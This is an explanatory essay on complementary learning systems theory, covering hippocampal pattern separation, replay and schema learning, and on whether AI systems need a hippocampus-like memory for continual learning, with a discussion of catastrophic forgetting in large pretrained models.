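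Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, their 2016 update of CLS theory, give 1% of neurons as an example of a sparse code and 20% as an example of a dense one. If each event activated a random selection from 1,000 neurons, the dense code would use 200 neurons per event, and any two events would share about 40 of them. The sparse code would use 10 neurons per event, and about nine times out of ten two events would share none, so storing one event would rarely affect the connections that another depends on. But real events can resemble each other. Two dinners with the same friend produce similar activity in the neocortex, and the dentate gyrus has to turn them into codes that are almost as different as random ones.

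The dentate gyrus sends signals to a region called CA3, where many neurons connect to each other. When an event activates a group of CA3 neurons, the connections between them strengthen and bind the parts of the event together. Kumaran and colleagues use the example of meeting a lion at a watering hole. In a simplified version, neurons A and B respond to the watering hole and neurons C and D to the lion, although real hippocampal neurons tend to respond to combinations of features. After the encounter, all four have strong connections to each other. If a neuron fires when at least two of its strongly connected neighbours are firing, then the next time the animal sees the watering hole, A and B activate C and D, so the animal remembers the lion and can stay away.

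This is pattern completion, the recovery of a whole memory from a part of it. It works best when pattern separation has already made similar memories distinct. If A and B also belonged to the memory of a zebra at the same watering hole, seeing the place would bring back both animals. CA3 passes the completed pattern to another region, CA1, which sends it back through the entorhinal cortex to the neocortex.

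Recordings from rats fit this description. As rats explored an eight-arm maze, a typical CA3 neuron fired only in a particular place, whereas a typical entorhinal neuron fired much more widely. Drugs that stop connections in the hippocampus from strengthening prevent rats from learning new routes but leave their earlier learning intact.

The stability-plasticity dilemma also exists within the hippocampus. *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Marcos, 2026) reports experiments in mice that changed the amount of inhibition in the dentate gyrus, meaning signals that quieten its neurons. Mice with less inhibition during learning later told similar experiences apart more easily, but their memories were more vulnerable to interference, especially when they had many to store. More inhibition made the memories stable, but the mice could no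 longer tell similar experiences apart.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that a hippocampus alone would not be enough, because its capacity is limited and it stores experiences in separate codes that don't capture what they have in common. But they accept that it can generalise more than the 1995 theory assumed. Suppose someone sees a woman walking a particular dog on Monday and a man walking the same dog on Tuesday. Thinking of the woman brings back the dog, which brings back the man, so the hippocampus can connect two people who never appeared together. It can do this by combining the two memories during recall, without slow training of the neocortex.

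### Replay in sleep and rest

The theory depends on the hippocampus reactivating its memories while the animal is doing something else. In the early 1990s Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found evidence of this by recording from 50 to 100 CA1 neurons at once in rats. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored one place tended to fire together again when it later rested or slept somewhere else. They had not done so when the rat slept before exploring, so the exploration must have caused the pattern.

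The activity came in bursts lasting about a tenth of a second. Researchers now call them sharp-wave ripples, because they contain oscillations of about 150 cycles per second. The bursts can replay a sequence of activity about ten times faster than it originally happened.

These recordings showed replay in the hippocampus, but in 1995 there was little direct evidence that replay reached the neocortex or that memory depended on it. Kumaran and colleagues cite better evidence from later studies, in which the hippocampus and neocortex interacted during replay. They also cite an experiment that interfered with replay directly, in which researchers taught genetically modified mice to fear a place and then used light to block the output of CA3. The mice had fewer ripples in CA1 and consolidated the memory less well. In 2026, Neuroscience News described work at NYU Langone that identified a group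 of "hub" neurons in CA1 linking the hippocampus with the cortex. These neurons were active while the animals moved around and repeated their waking patterns in ripples during sleep.

The hippocampus need not replay all memories equally often. An animal may visit a watering hole a hundred times and meet a lion once, and a system that learned equally from each visit would learn that the place was 99% safe. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus replays rewarding or surprising events more often, so that the neocortex is "not a slave to the statistics of its environment". Replay mainly protected old knowledge in the original theory, but in the revised theory it also influences which experiences the neocortex learns most from.

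### When the neocortex learns quickly

In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that the neocortex can sometimes learn much faster than CLS theory had suggested. McClelland (2013) describes their experiment in detail in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*. Tse's team trained rats in an arena 1.6 metres across, where each of six flavours of food had its own hiding place. At the start of a trial, a rat tasted one flavour and then had to dig in the right place to find more of it. The rats improved gradually over many daily sessions.

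The researchers then replaced two of the flavours with new ones in new places, and gave the rats a single trial with each. The next day the rats searched in the right places. A day after that, the researchers damaged the hippocampus of some of the rats. Once they had recovered, these rats still remembered both the new flavours and the old ones. Consolidation had taken two days at most, compared with weeks in Kim and Fanselow's rats.

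The difference was that the rats already had a schema, an organised body of knowledge that the new facts could fit into. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats did not improve after one trial with new flavours. Rats with a schema still needed the hippocampus to learn, since those with damage to it could not learn any further flavours in the familiar arena. Schemas help people too. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory*, a 2026 paper on learning movements, lists many experiments in which people remembered new material, such as the locations of faces or scenes from films, better when it fitted what they already knew.

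McClelland realised that his penguin had been unusually hard to learn because it contradicted what the network had already learned about birds. He returned to Rumelhart's network and taught it two facts, without interleaving, about either the penguin, a trout that swims like other fish, or a cardinal that flies like other birds. The network learned about the trout or the cardinal quickly and with little interference. The penguin took many more presentations and again disrupted the network's knowledge of other animals.

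A trout can share the code that the network already uses for salmon and sunfish, so the network mainly has to connect the new name to that code. No existing code suits a penguin. Similarly, McRae and Hetherington found that pretrained networks could learn new examples from a familiar domain without catastrophic interference. How fast a neocortex-like network can safely learn therefore depends on what it has already learned, and interleaving sometimes wastes time. In McClelland's simulation, it slowed the learning of the trout and the cardinal while preventing very little damage.

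The simulation explains why fast learning can be safe, but it used facts about animals in place of locations in an arena, and McClelland acknowledged that it left out most of the biology. The rats also had a working hippocampus for up to 48 hours after the new trials, so it may have replayed them many times before the surgery. Even so, the finding narrows the original argument for slow learning, because it means the neocortex needs slow, interleaved practice mostly for things that don't fit what it has already learned.

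### Whether every memory should move

McClelland and colleagues described how memories could move to the neocortex, but they did not consider when this might do harm. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, argue that the brain should consolidate a memory only if doing so improves its predictions. They tested the idea with a model in three parts. A "teacher" represents the environment, a "student" represents the neocortex and a "notebook" represents the hippocampus. The teacher produces an output y from a list of inputs x:

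$$y = \bar{w} \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

The weights w̄ are the real pattern in the environment, and ε is random noise. The notebook stores P experiences at once and replays them to the student, which adjusts its own weights w by gradient descent. The student's memory error is its average squared error on the stored experiences, and its generalisation error is the average over all the experiences that the teacher could produce in future:

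$$E_{\text{memory}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\left(y_\mu - w \cdot x_\mu\right)^2$$

$$E_{\text{generalisation}} = \left\langle \left(y - w \cdot x\right)^2 \right\rangle$$

Replay always reduced the memory error, but its effect on generalisation depended on the noise. With no noise, the more the notebook replayed its experiences, the better the student generalised. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, replay helped at first, but then the student started to learn the noise as well (overfitting) and its predictions got worse. When the noise was 20 times as strong as the signal, any replay made generalisation worse.

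Sun and colleagues give the example of a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. It is useful for her to learn that birds can swim and that fresh strawberries taste sweet. Her father's shirt is the same colour as the strawberries, but if her neocortex learned this as a general rule, she would make worse predictions about shirts. Her hippocampus can keep the detail as part of her memory of the day. The neocortex should learn connections that are reliable, even if they are arbitrary, like the name of France's capital.

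The model also helps explain why the effects of hippocampal damage differ between studies. The student gradually learns predictable experiences, so losing the notebook mostly affects recent memories of them. Unpredictable experiences stay in the notebook, so losing it erases both old and new memories of them. But researchers have no agreed way to measure how predictable the tasks in past experiments were, so Sun and colleagues had to rely on assumptions to match them to the model. They also don't identify how the brain would judge predictability. It might use a crude shortcut, such as how often something comes up, and so consolidate a false rumour because many people repeat it.

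The model supports a more limited case for two systems than the 1995 paper made. The student and notebook together generalised better than either alone, but their advantage over the student alone was largest with a moderate amount of fairly predictable data. With very little data or a lot of noise, the student could not learn much with or without the notebook. It did not need replay when fresh data was plentiful, because it could learn directly from the environment.

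Other theories also hold that some memories stay in the hippocampus permanently. According to multiple trace theory, the hippocampus stores a new trace of a memory each time a person recalls it, so an old memory has many traces there. In trace transformation theory, the hippocampus keeps the details of a memory while the neocortex develops a less detailed version. In contextual binding theory, the hippocampus permanently stores the links between things and the context in which they occurred.

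These theories predict that a patient without a hippocampus should know that a wedding 30 years ago took place but be unable to relive it, because the details always stay in the hippocampus. The standard account of consolidation predicts that the patient should be able to describe the day in detail, because the whole memory has moved to the neocortex. Sun and colleagues report that a growing number of experiments have found memories that depend on the hippocampus permanently, and Kumaran and colleagues accept that this may be true of specific details.

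The two views may be compatible. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes a model in which connections that bypass the hippocampus gradually learn to do its work. If they learn everything, the memory no longer needs the hippocampus, as in standard consolidation, but if something limits the transfer, the memory depends on the hippocampus for life. The theories all hold that the hippocampus records events and the neocortex holds general knowledge, but they differ over whether the hippocampus is a temporary store.

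### Protecting memories within a neuron

*Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*, a modelling study by Onasch, Miehl and colleagues published in *Neuron* in August 2026, proposes a way for overlapping memories to survive in the same network. The researchers simulated neurons with several dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. Learning can change any of a neuron's connections in most artificial networks, but in this model inhibitory neurons determine which branches can change in a given context and protect the others. A neuron could therefore help to store different memories on different branches.

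*How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from SyNergy, the Munich research cluster to which one of the model's authors belongs, reports that groups of neurons in the model could overlap without erasing each other's connections and could recall a whole pattern from part of it. In one task, the network used sounds to tell apart images that looked ambiguous on their own. The approach is similar to giving each task its own module, except that memories share neurons and have separate connections.

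Some experiments support parts of this idea. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* describes a 2015 study by Cichon and Gan, who found that learning different movements strengthened connections on different dendrites in living animals. A human imaging study, *Hippocampus and neocortical inhibitory engrams protect against memory interference*, found that the hippocampus and neocortex both keep similar memories apart. When the researchers used a weak electric current to reduce an inhibitory chemical in the neocortex, memories there interfered with each other more. But no experiment has yet confirmed the 2026 mechanism, as The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) notes.

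If the mechanism is real, the neocortex may be able to protect old knowledge with much less interleaved practice than CLS theory requires. It would be harder for dendrites to replace the hippocampus altogether, since H.M. still had dendrites and inhibitory neurons throughout the rest of his neocortex but could not remember what had happened that morning. The model also relies on context signals to select the right branches, much as a system of separate modules has to select a module for each input.

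### A small version in software

Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*, built a two-part system to test whether pattern separation and completion could reduce forgetting in a machine. The slow part is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code (here, 48 numbers) and then rebuilds the image from it. The fast part is a modern Hopfield network, which stores individual codes and, when given a cue, settles on one of them.

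The researchers trained the system on five pairs of handwritten digits, starting with 0 and 1. After the system learned the first pair, the Hopfield network stored the codes of about 600 of those images, or 5%. While the system learned the next pair, the researchers fed random noise to the Hopfield network, which settled on stored codes. The autoencoder turned these codes back into images and trained on one old image for every new one. The researchers repeated this process for the remaining pairs.

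To measure how much the two-part system retained, the researchers had it rebuild images it had not seen before and checked whether a separate program could recognise the digits. The program recognised 89.71% of them, compared with 67.75% for an autoencoder that learned the digit pairs in order without replay and 95.55% for one that trained on all ten digits together. The two-part system therefore avoided about four-fifths of the loss from learning in sequence.

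This is a fairly easy test of memory, since the system receives each digit as input while reconstructing it. Even the autoencoder with no protection got two-thirds right. The Hopfield network holds compressed codes of hundreds of real images, although the paper describes the method as working without a stored set of examples to replay. The method is therefore closer to ordinary replay than to Robins's pseudopatterns, which required no record of the old examples.

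As Jun and colleagues expected, the Hopfield network kept images of the same digit further apart than the autoencoder did, a form of pattern separation. To test completion, they covered the middle of each image with a black square. The autoencoder restored the images better alone than with the Hopfield network, so they concluded that completion belongs to the autoencoder, which represents the neocortex. CLS theory instead places completion in CA3, part of the hippocampus. The disagreement probably comes from the test, which used images that the Hopfield network had never stored. Repairing an unfamiliar 4 requires general knowledge of what a 4 looks like, but you can't remember the lion at the watering hole without a record of that encounter.

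## The argument that AI needs a hippocampus, and who makes it

CLS theory describes brains, but some researchers draw a conclusion from it about machines. In full, the argument goes:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to learn continually.
2. Continual learning requires a fast store for events, and a process that consolidates them into a slower, general store.
3. Language models have no fast store for events and no consolidation.
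4. Language models therefore cannot be generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. The conclusion applies only to language models as engineers build them now. If engineers can add the missing parts, the argument becomes advice about what to add.

This argument does not come from the main papers on CLS theory. The 1995 paper appeared more than 20 years before today's language models, and the 2016 update also came too early to assess them. But the computer scientist Sangjun Park reads the update as agreeing that intelligent agents need something like a hippocampus.

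### Park's case for explicit memory

Park, who works at the University of Texas at Austin and Cognizant AI Labs, comes closest to making the whole argument. In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, Park defines general AI as a system with human-level ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge in every area of thought, and argues that language models will not reach that level without explicit memory. Park reviews other researchers' neuroscience and reports no new brain experiments.

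The case starts by comparing a model's weights to implicit memory. A driver who has to stop suddenly brakes before thinking about it. According to Park, a model produces its next word in a similar way. The prompt triggers a learned response, and the model doesn't reconstruct any past event.

Park applies the comparison even to models that write out their reasoning. A person can work out 17 × 6 by adding 10 × 6 and 7 × 6, because they know what multiplication means. A model may write the same steps, but Park likens this to using an abacus, where someone who has learned the rules for moving the beads can get 102 without understanding the numbers.

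In Park's view, people need explicit memory to plan, reason about complex problems, imagine the future and judge what they do and don't know. If models have only implicit memory, that would explain several of their faults. A model makes things up partly because it has no record of where it learned anything, so it has little to check a claim against. It can plan within its context window, but it would lose track of a year-long project of daily tasks.

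The evidence for this comes largely from people with brain injuries. McDowell (2026) introduces an interview with Demis Hassabis, who studied the hippocampus before helping to found the AI company DeepMind. In 2007, Hassabis showed that patients with hippocampal damage had trouble imagining rich scenes as well as remembering the past. Park cites this work, along with studies of H.M., as evidence that the hippocampus is a cause of these abilities. Park also cites experiments that used light to control neurons in animals. Switching off the CA1 region interfered with recalling old memories, and switching on a particular group of neurons in the dentate gyrus could create false ones.

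These studies are good evidence that brains use the hippocampus to remember and imagine, but much weaker evidence that reasoning depends on it. H.M. was as intelligent after his operation as before, although he had learned to reason before he lost his hippocampus.

### Eight requirements for an artificial hippocampus

Park describes the missing memory as a function that runs whenever the system experiences something:

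$$f_{\text{memory}}: (E, M) \to (\Delta M, Y)$$

E is the current experience, encoded by the rest of the network as a list of numbers, and M is the current state of the memory. The function returns a change to the memory, ΔM, and a retrieved memory, Y. Park sets eight requirements for the function, most modelled on the hippocampus.

The memory must first turn the experience into a sparse index, S, a list of n numbers that are nearly all zero:

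$$S = \text{sparsify}(E), \qquad \lVert S \rVert_0 \ll n$$

The symbol ‖S‖₀ stands for how many of the numbers are not zero. Each of these active entries points to a row in a table, P, and combining the rows recovers roughly the original experience:

$$P^{\top} S \approx E$$

Similar experiences must also have indexes that are less similar than the experiences themselves. This is pattern separation:

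$$\text{sim}(S_1, S_2) < \text{sim}(E_1, E_2)$$

A second table, A, holds the strength of the link between every pair of index entries. Storing an experience strengthens the links among its active entries. It may also weaken their links to inactive entries, so that the memory gradually forgets and doesn't fill up. To recall an experience from a part of it, the memory follows the links from the partial index:

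$$S_{\text{retrieved}} = \sigma(A\,S_{\text{partial}}), \qquad Y = P^{\top} S_{\text{retrieved}}$$

Here σ is a rule that keeps only the strongest entries. This is pattern completion.

Suppose the index has eight entries and the links all start at 0. A woman mentions that her sister Ana is allergic to peanuts, which activates entries 2, 5 and 7, and the memory raises the links among them to 1. A week later she mentions Ana again, which activates only entry 2. Following the links gives entries 2, 5 and 7 a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. This recovers the full index, which table P converts back into the fact that Ana is allergic to peanuts.

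Suppose another event activates entries 1, 4 and 7. The memory raises the links among them by 1 and weakens the links from entry 7 to entries 2 and 5, say to 0.8. If σ keeps the three strongest entries, a cue to entry 2 still brings back the allergy, but a cue to entry 7 now brings back the later event. The two events interfere because they share entry 7, so the memory also needs pattern separation.

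The other requirements concern when and why the memory changes. It must keep changing as experiences arrive, and it must be able to recall an experience from a part of it at the very next step, after a single exposure. The changes must also not depend directly on a prediction, p, or on its error, e:

$$\nabla_{p,e}\,\Delta M = 0$$

This rules out ordinary gradient descent, which stops changing the weights once the loss is at its minimum. Park points out that people remember things whether they predicted them correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

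Park accepts that nobody is likely to build a memory with all eight properties at once, and suggests that researchers begin with smaller problems, such as finding an alternative to gradient descent. A system that met every requirement would remember Ana's allergy, but nothing on the list would make the model itself a better cook, because Park leaves consolidation for later work. The design therefore includes the fast store from the argument's second premise but not the process that is supposed to train the slow one.

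### Why models without explicit memory do so well

If explicit memory is essential, it is surprising that language models can do so much without it. Park attributes this to scale and optimisation. People can learn only so much implicitly from one lifetime of experience, whereas a model trains on more text than anyone could read. Gradient descent also calculates a separate adjustment for every weight, which Park thinks would be too demanding for any brain.

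Machines can also tolerate far more mistakes than animals can. An animal that gets sick from a fruit can't eat it hundreds more times to form a habit of avoiding it, so it has to remember the first time. A program can fail millions of times in a simulation with little harm to itself. Park argues that this helps most when the possible actions are well defined and a computer can check the results with little computation. In mathematics, for example, a model can propose proofs and a checking program can reject the wrong ones.

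This explanation reasonably predicts that models should do best where data is plentiful or answers are easy to check, and worst where they have few chances to learn. But it also weakens the original claim, because if enough data and practice can make up for the lack of explicit memory in mathematics, they might do so in other areas too. Park replies that developers would have to keep supplying the data, so the system could never improve by itself. That is a serious limitation for an assistant at a new company, where the useful data is about what happened last week, but it matters less for work that changes slowly enough for the next version of the model to catch up.

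Park's evidence from language models has a similar problem. In the paper, ChatGPT-5, a system from 2025, adds up a row of 108 ones and gets 120, although it got the answer right when the row was half as long. It also failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle and to swap the letters *a* and *e* in its writing when instructed. Park takes such failures as signs that the model has no explicit grasp of the rules. But Park does not count a later model's success as evidence of explicit memory, because the developer may have trained it on similar problems.

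That caution is sensible, since companies do train models on their past failures. But it means ordinary tests can support the theory but hardly ever count against it. Park suggests a fairer test, which is to train a model on addition and the definition of multiplication, but on no multiplication problems, and see whether it can multiply. Success would be strong evidence of explicit memory. Park also suggests testing whether a model can keep track of a rapidly changing situation over a long period without writing down each change. Written notes aren't allowed because they could turn the task into a chain of simple rules.

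### The dispute with CLS theorists

Park argues that a language model lacks semantic memory as well as episodic memory, and so rejects the CLS theorists' comparison between a model and the neocortex. A child who can add needs little practice to subtract after hearing that subtraction is addition in reverse. Researchers found that language models often failed at this kind of reversal, and that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" frequently could not answer when asked about B. Some models also failed to combine two related facts they had learned.

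Models place related words close together in their internal codes. Park argues that this does not show they organise knowledge by meaning, because statistics alone can produce the same pattern. Word2vec, a much simpler program, produced it in 2013 after learning only from which words appeared near each other. Subtracting its code for "man" from its code for "king" and adding its code for "woman" gave roughly the code for "queen".

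Park seems to misread the theory in two other arguments. He argues that a language model can't be like the neocortex because it learns only from prediction errors. But the networks McClelland and colleagues used to simulate the neocortex also learned from errors, including the one they taught about penguins. Park also argues that the neocortex is naturally stable, whereas a language model can lose old knowledge during fine-tuning. But CLS theory predicts this kind of forgetting in a neocortex without a hippocampus, and it happened to the penguin network when it was trained on new facts alone.

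The dispute affects what engineers should build. If the weights already work like semantic memory, it might be enough to add a store for events and a way to learn from it. If Park is right, such a store would index the codes of a network that doesn't understand what it represents. Park acknowledges that the question is open and that the proposed memory would depend on the answer.

### Researchers who accept only part of the argument

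Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist known for his models of the hippocampus, makes a more cautious claim in *The memory systems of the human brain and generative artificial intelligence* (2024). A person asked who came to dinner yesterday can recall the guests, then the room, the conversation and how good the food was. Rolls compares this to the way a language model continues a text from its beginning, but he thinks the brain does it by very different means. In his account, each connection in the hippocampus changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Training a language model requires calculating how every weight contributed to the error, and Rolls sees no plausible way for the brain to do this.

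Rolls also contrasts the brain's separate systems for events and general knowledge with GPT-4, which was slow and expensive to update. He concludes that AI systems "might benefit from these different types of architecture and memory systems", but he does not say that general AI is impossible without them. Some of his other contrasts are out of date. He wrote that generative AI was notorious for failing at logical and spatial reasoning, citing a 2023 test of ChatGPT-4, but models have since become much better at reasoning.

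Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), computer scientists at the University of Washington, make a similar proposal in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, with more detail about replay. They accept that the context window already gives a model an episodic memory of recent input, but the model loses anything from before the window. They want models to write important episodes to a separate memory and then train on them during an offline "sleep" phase. The system would also recombine pieces of different episodes, so that the model could train on situations it had never encountered. They present this as a way to make AI safer, more efficient and more like human intelligence.

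Rao and colleagues disagree with Park about what a hippocampus should store. Rao's group suggests using prediction errors to select which episodes to keep, so that the memory fills up with surprising events. Park argues that it's often impossible to tell at the time what will be useful, so a system should store a great deal first and select what to consolidate later. A remark about peanuts, for example, may not seem surprising or important until someone is planning a dinner. However, a system that stores almost everything needs a good way to search it.

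Hassabis accepts more of the argument than Rolls does. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the hippocampus, helped write the 2016 update of CLS theory, and gave several interviews on the subject in 2026 as chief executive of Google DeepMind. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that learning is "almost a defining feature" of general AI. He wanted models to learn from their users in a way that changed the model itself, and said this "has not been cracked yet". But he expected models to learn after release, saying "I think that's going to happen".

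In April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview for company founders, he still listed continual learning and some aspects of memory among the problems that must be solved to reach general AI. He thought there was about a 50% chance that solving them would take one or two big new ideas. Otherwise, smaller improvements to existing techniques might be enough.

Hassabis was unimpressed by the habit of putting everything into the context window. He said that even with a perfect memory of tens of millions of tokens, a model would have to find the right item for each decision, which takes resources. A million tokens would hold only about 20 minutes of live video, he said, which is far too little for an assistant that needs to follow somebody's life for a month or two.

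In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, he said of the brain's consolidation that "maybe we need something like that". He also expected language models to be a key component of any general AI, so he rejected the strong form of the argument's conclusion. His company sold language models and had a commercial interest in the problem being solvable, but he had also spent years studying the brain's solution. He treated that solution as a source of ideas and did not claim it was the only one that would work.

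Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who also worked on the loss-of-plasticity experiments, argues for continual learning without appealing to the brain. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be approximate, so the agent has to keep updating it. Sutton finds the term "continual learning" odd, because "All learning is continual".

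Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, but he doesn't think the brain's division of labour is the only way to supply the rest. According to Sequoia Capital, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which resets a network's least useful units. If so, a single network might learn continually without a separate store for events. The published experiments don't establish this, because they measured only how well a network learned new tasks. Sutton's view therefore supports the first premise, that general AI needs continual learning, better than it supports a particular alternative to the second.

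### Whether AI needs the parts or only the functions

Versolexis quotes Hassabis as calling the brain "the only existence proof we have" of general intelligence. As an existence proof, the brain shows that a system with a hippocampus can be generally intelligent, but not that general intelligence requires one. Every generally intelligent system so far has also needed sleep and oxygen, and few people think AI will need either.

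Park anticipates this objection and says that AI need not copy the brain's physical structure, because the same computations should produce the same abilities in silicon as in neurons. Park therefore describes adapting the brain's design as a "promising pathway". That is a sound reason to try the design, but it doesn't show that general AI requires explicit memory, since other computations might achieve the same result.

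The better argument for two stores is that fast and slow learning conflict. They conflict in machines as much as in brains, so a system that learns both single events and general patterns probably needs to keep the two apart somehow. But the conflict is between two ways of changing the same weights, and it does little to determine the form of the fast store, which could be a network like CA3, a list of past examples or a text file.

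DeepMind had already borrowed one function of the hippocampus, replay, without copying most of its parts. In 2013 its DQN program learned to play Atari video games partly by replaying its past experiences, an idea that Hassabis told Y Combinator came partly from neuroscience. The program kept the experiences in ordinary computer memory. It didn't need a dentate gyrus to give them separate codes, because a computer can store each one at a different address. DQN shows that replay can be useful without an imitation of the hippocampus, but it doesn't show that the same method would work for a general assistant, because games are much simpler than daily life.

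Some of Park's eight requirements describe functions in this sense, such as storing an experience at once and recalling the whole of it from a part. Others specify how the memory has to work. Park criticises Titans, a network that memorises information while in use, because its updates depend on the gradient of a loss. A person who wants an assistant to remember Ana's allergy has reason to care about this only if it makes the memory worse. It might, if the assistant failed to store unsurprising facts, but engineers could test for that.

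The argument is most persuasive when "fast store" switches between two meanings. The first is a network with sparse codes and links like those in the hippocampus. Ordinary language models lack one, but nobody has shown that continual learning requires it. The second is anything that records events immediately and can find them again. It is much more plausible that continual learning requires this, but a model with saved notes may already have it.

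Park replies to this too, arguing that in ordinary retrieval systems, the stored text sits unchanged until the application copies some of it into the context window. Until then, the model has no information about what is stored. The system must also select what to record as it arrives, and converting a continuous stream of sights and sounds into text would take a great deal of computation. These weaknesses are real, but they mostly concern how well the software does the job, and better software might do it without copying the hippocampus.

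Consolidation raises the same question. A system could replay its notes each night to update its weights, as the Washington group proposes, or it could reorganise the notes into general lessons and leave the weights unchanged. The second approach has no obvious counterpart in CLS theory, but it could still count as continual learning.

### Growing up with a damaged hippocampus

People who lose much of their hippocampus in childhood offer a test of the argument because, unlike H.M., they have to acquire most of their knowledge after the injury. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, one since birth, one since age four and one since age nine. Psychologists call their condition developmental amnesia. All three had very poor memory for everyday events, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their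 language, reading and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

Park cites this study to show that fluent language doesn't depend on remembering events, which would explain why language models write so well. But the study is also a problem for the claim that a learner needs a good event store to build up general knowledge. These children remembered very little of how they had spent their days, yet had learned a great deal about the world. Their semantic memory had developed fairly normally despite severe damage to the hippocampus, although Park counts semantic memory as part of the explicit memory that depends on the hippocampus and the regions around it.

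CLS theory can partly account for these cases, because the neocortex can learn slowly from repetition and schools repeat most of what they teach. A machine might likewise keep learning general knowledge without storing particular events, if the same material recurred often enough. It would have more trouble learning a fact that came up only once.

Other memory researchers replied that the three young people still had some ability to learn from events. Their injuries had not destroyed the whole hippocampus, and the remaining tissue might have been enough for them to accumulate facts over many years of school. The cases therefore don't show what a brain could learn without any hippocampus.

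The three also depended heavily on other people. They could not safely manage alone because they had trouble finding their way around, keeping track of dates and appointments, and recounting what they had done that day. A language model with no record of its work has similar difficulties in a job that depends on what happened yesterday, however much general knowledge it has. The cases are better evidence that an independent worker needs memory for events than that a learner needs it to acquire knowledge. They don't show whether that memory has to be inside the learner or whether reliable notes would be enough.

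## How much large pretrained models still forget

McCloskey and Cohen found catastrophic forgetting in a network that had only 50 hidden units and no training before it began learning arithmetic. A large language model has billions of weights and is pretrained on a vast amount of text. If such a model forgets much less, the case that AI needs a system like the hippocampus is weaker.

In his 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that large models forget much less than small ones. Developers train a language model in stages. After pretraining on general text, they often add "mid-training" on data that bridges the gap to the later stages. Next come supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a program rewards the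 better ones. The material changes greatly between stages, and Lampinen argues that this training would not work at all if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. He thinks earlier researchers overestimated the problem partly because they studied small networks.

The argument sets an upper limit on forgetting, because a model that can still discuss the French Revolution after its final training stage can't have lost most of what it learned in the first. But the argument doesn't show how much the model did lose, or how hard its developers worked to prevent greater losses.

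### Why larger networks interfere less

One explanation is that a larger network has more room. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, including Lampinen, tested this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) by hiding a puzzle in ordinary pretraining text. To solve it, a model had to compare two tokens using an order the researchers made up. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger ones learned the puzzle when it appeared rarely.

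Models also learned less when 100 puzzles arrived together every 100 steps than when one arrived at every step, although the total was the same. Larger models kept more of what they had learned between batches. According to the researchers, a large model soon masters the common material, so its errors there become small and further training on it hardly changes the weights. They say a small model never masters it and keeps overwriting what it has just learned about the puzzle. Because the puzzle always came back, this experiment shows how well a model retains something between reminders, but not whether it would retain it without any.

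Wide networks, which have many units in each layer, may also benefit from geometry. One small training step on a new task changes the loss on an old task by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\left(\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}\right)$$

If the slopes for two weights are (2, 0) on the old task and (−1, 3) on the new one, a step on the new task with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.02. If the two lists of slopes are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), the step leaves the old loss almost unchanged. Two random directions are more likely to be nearly orthogonal when there are more weights. Huang and colleagues measured how similar the slopes from ordinary text were to those from their puzzle, for the neurons most involved in the puzzle, on a scale where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.10 in a model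 with 20 million weights and less than 0.0001 in a model with a billion.

Earlier evidence on whether wider image networks forget less was mixed. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), networks learned handwritten digits at five different angles, one angle after another. Widening the layers from 32 units to 2,048 reduced average forgetting from 36.9 percentage points to 26.7, so a 64-fold increase in width removed only about a quarter of the forgetting. The wider networks' gradients were closer to orthogonal, and more of the gradient values were near zero, so each new task needed to change fewer weights. Adding layers didn't help. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that width made very little difference in three other kinds of image network, and *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that training wide networks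 to high accuracy increased their forgetting.

### What pretraining adds

Size seems to help more after pretraining. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained image networks on about 14 million pictures, then trained them to recognise five categories, including aeroplanes and cats, followed by five others, including dogs and ships. A network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study of similar tasks, a network lost nearly 40% with no protection, 20% with elastic weight consolidation and 5% with replay, so the largest pretrained network forgot less without protection than the earlier network did with either method.

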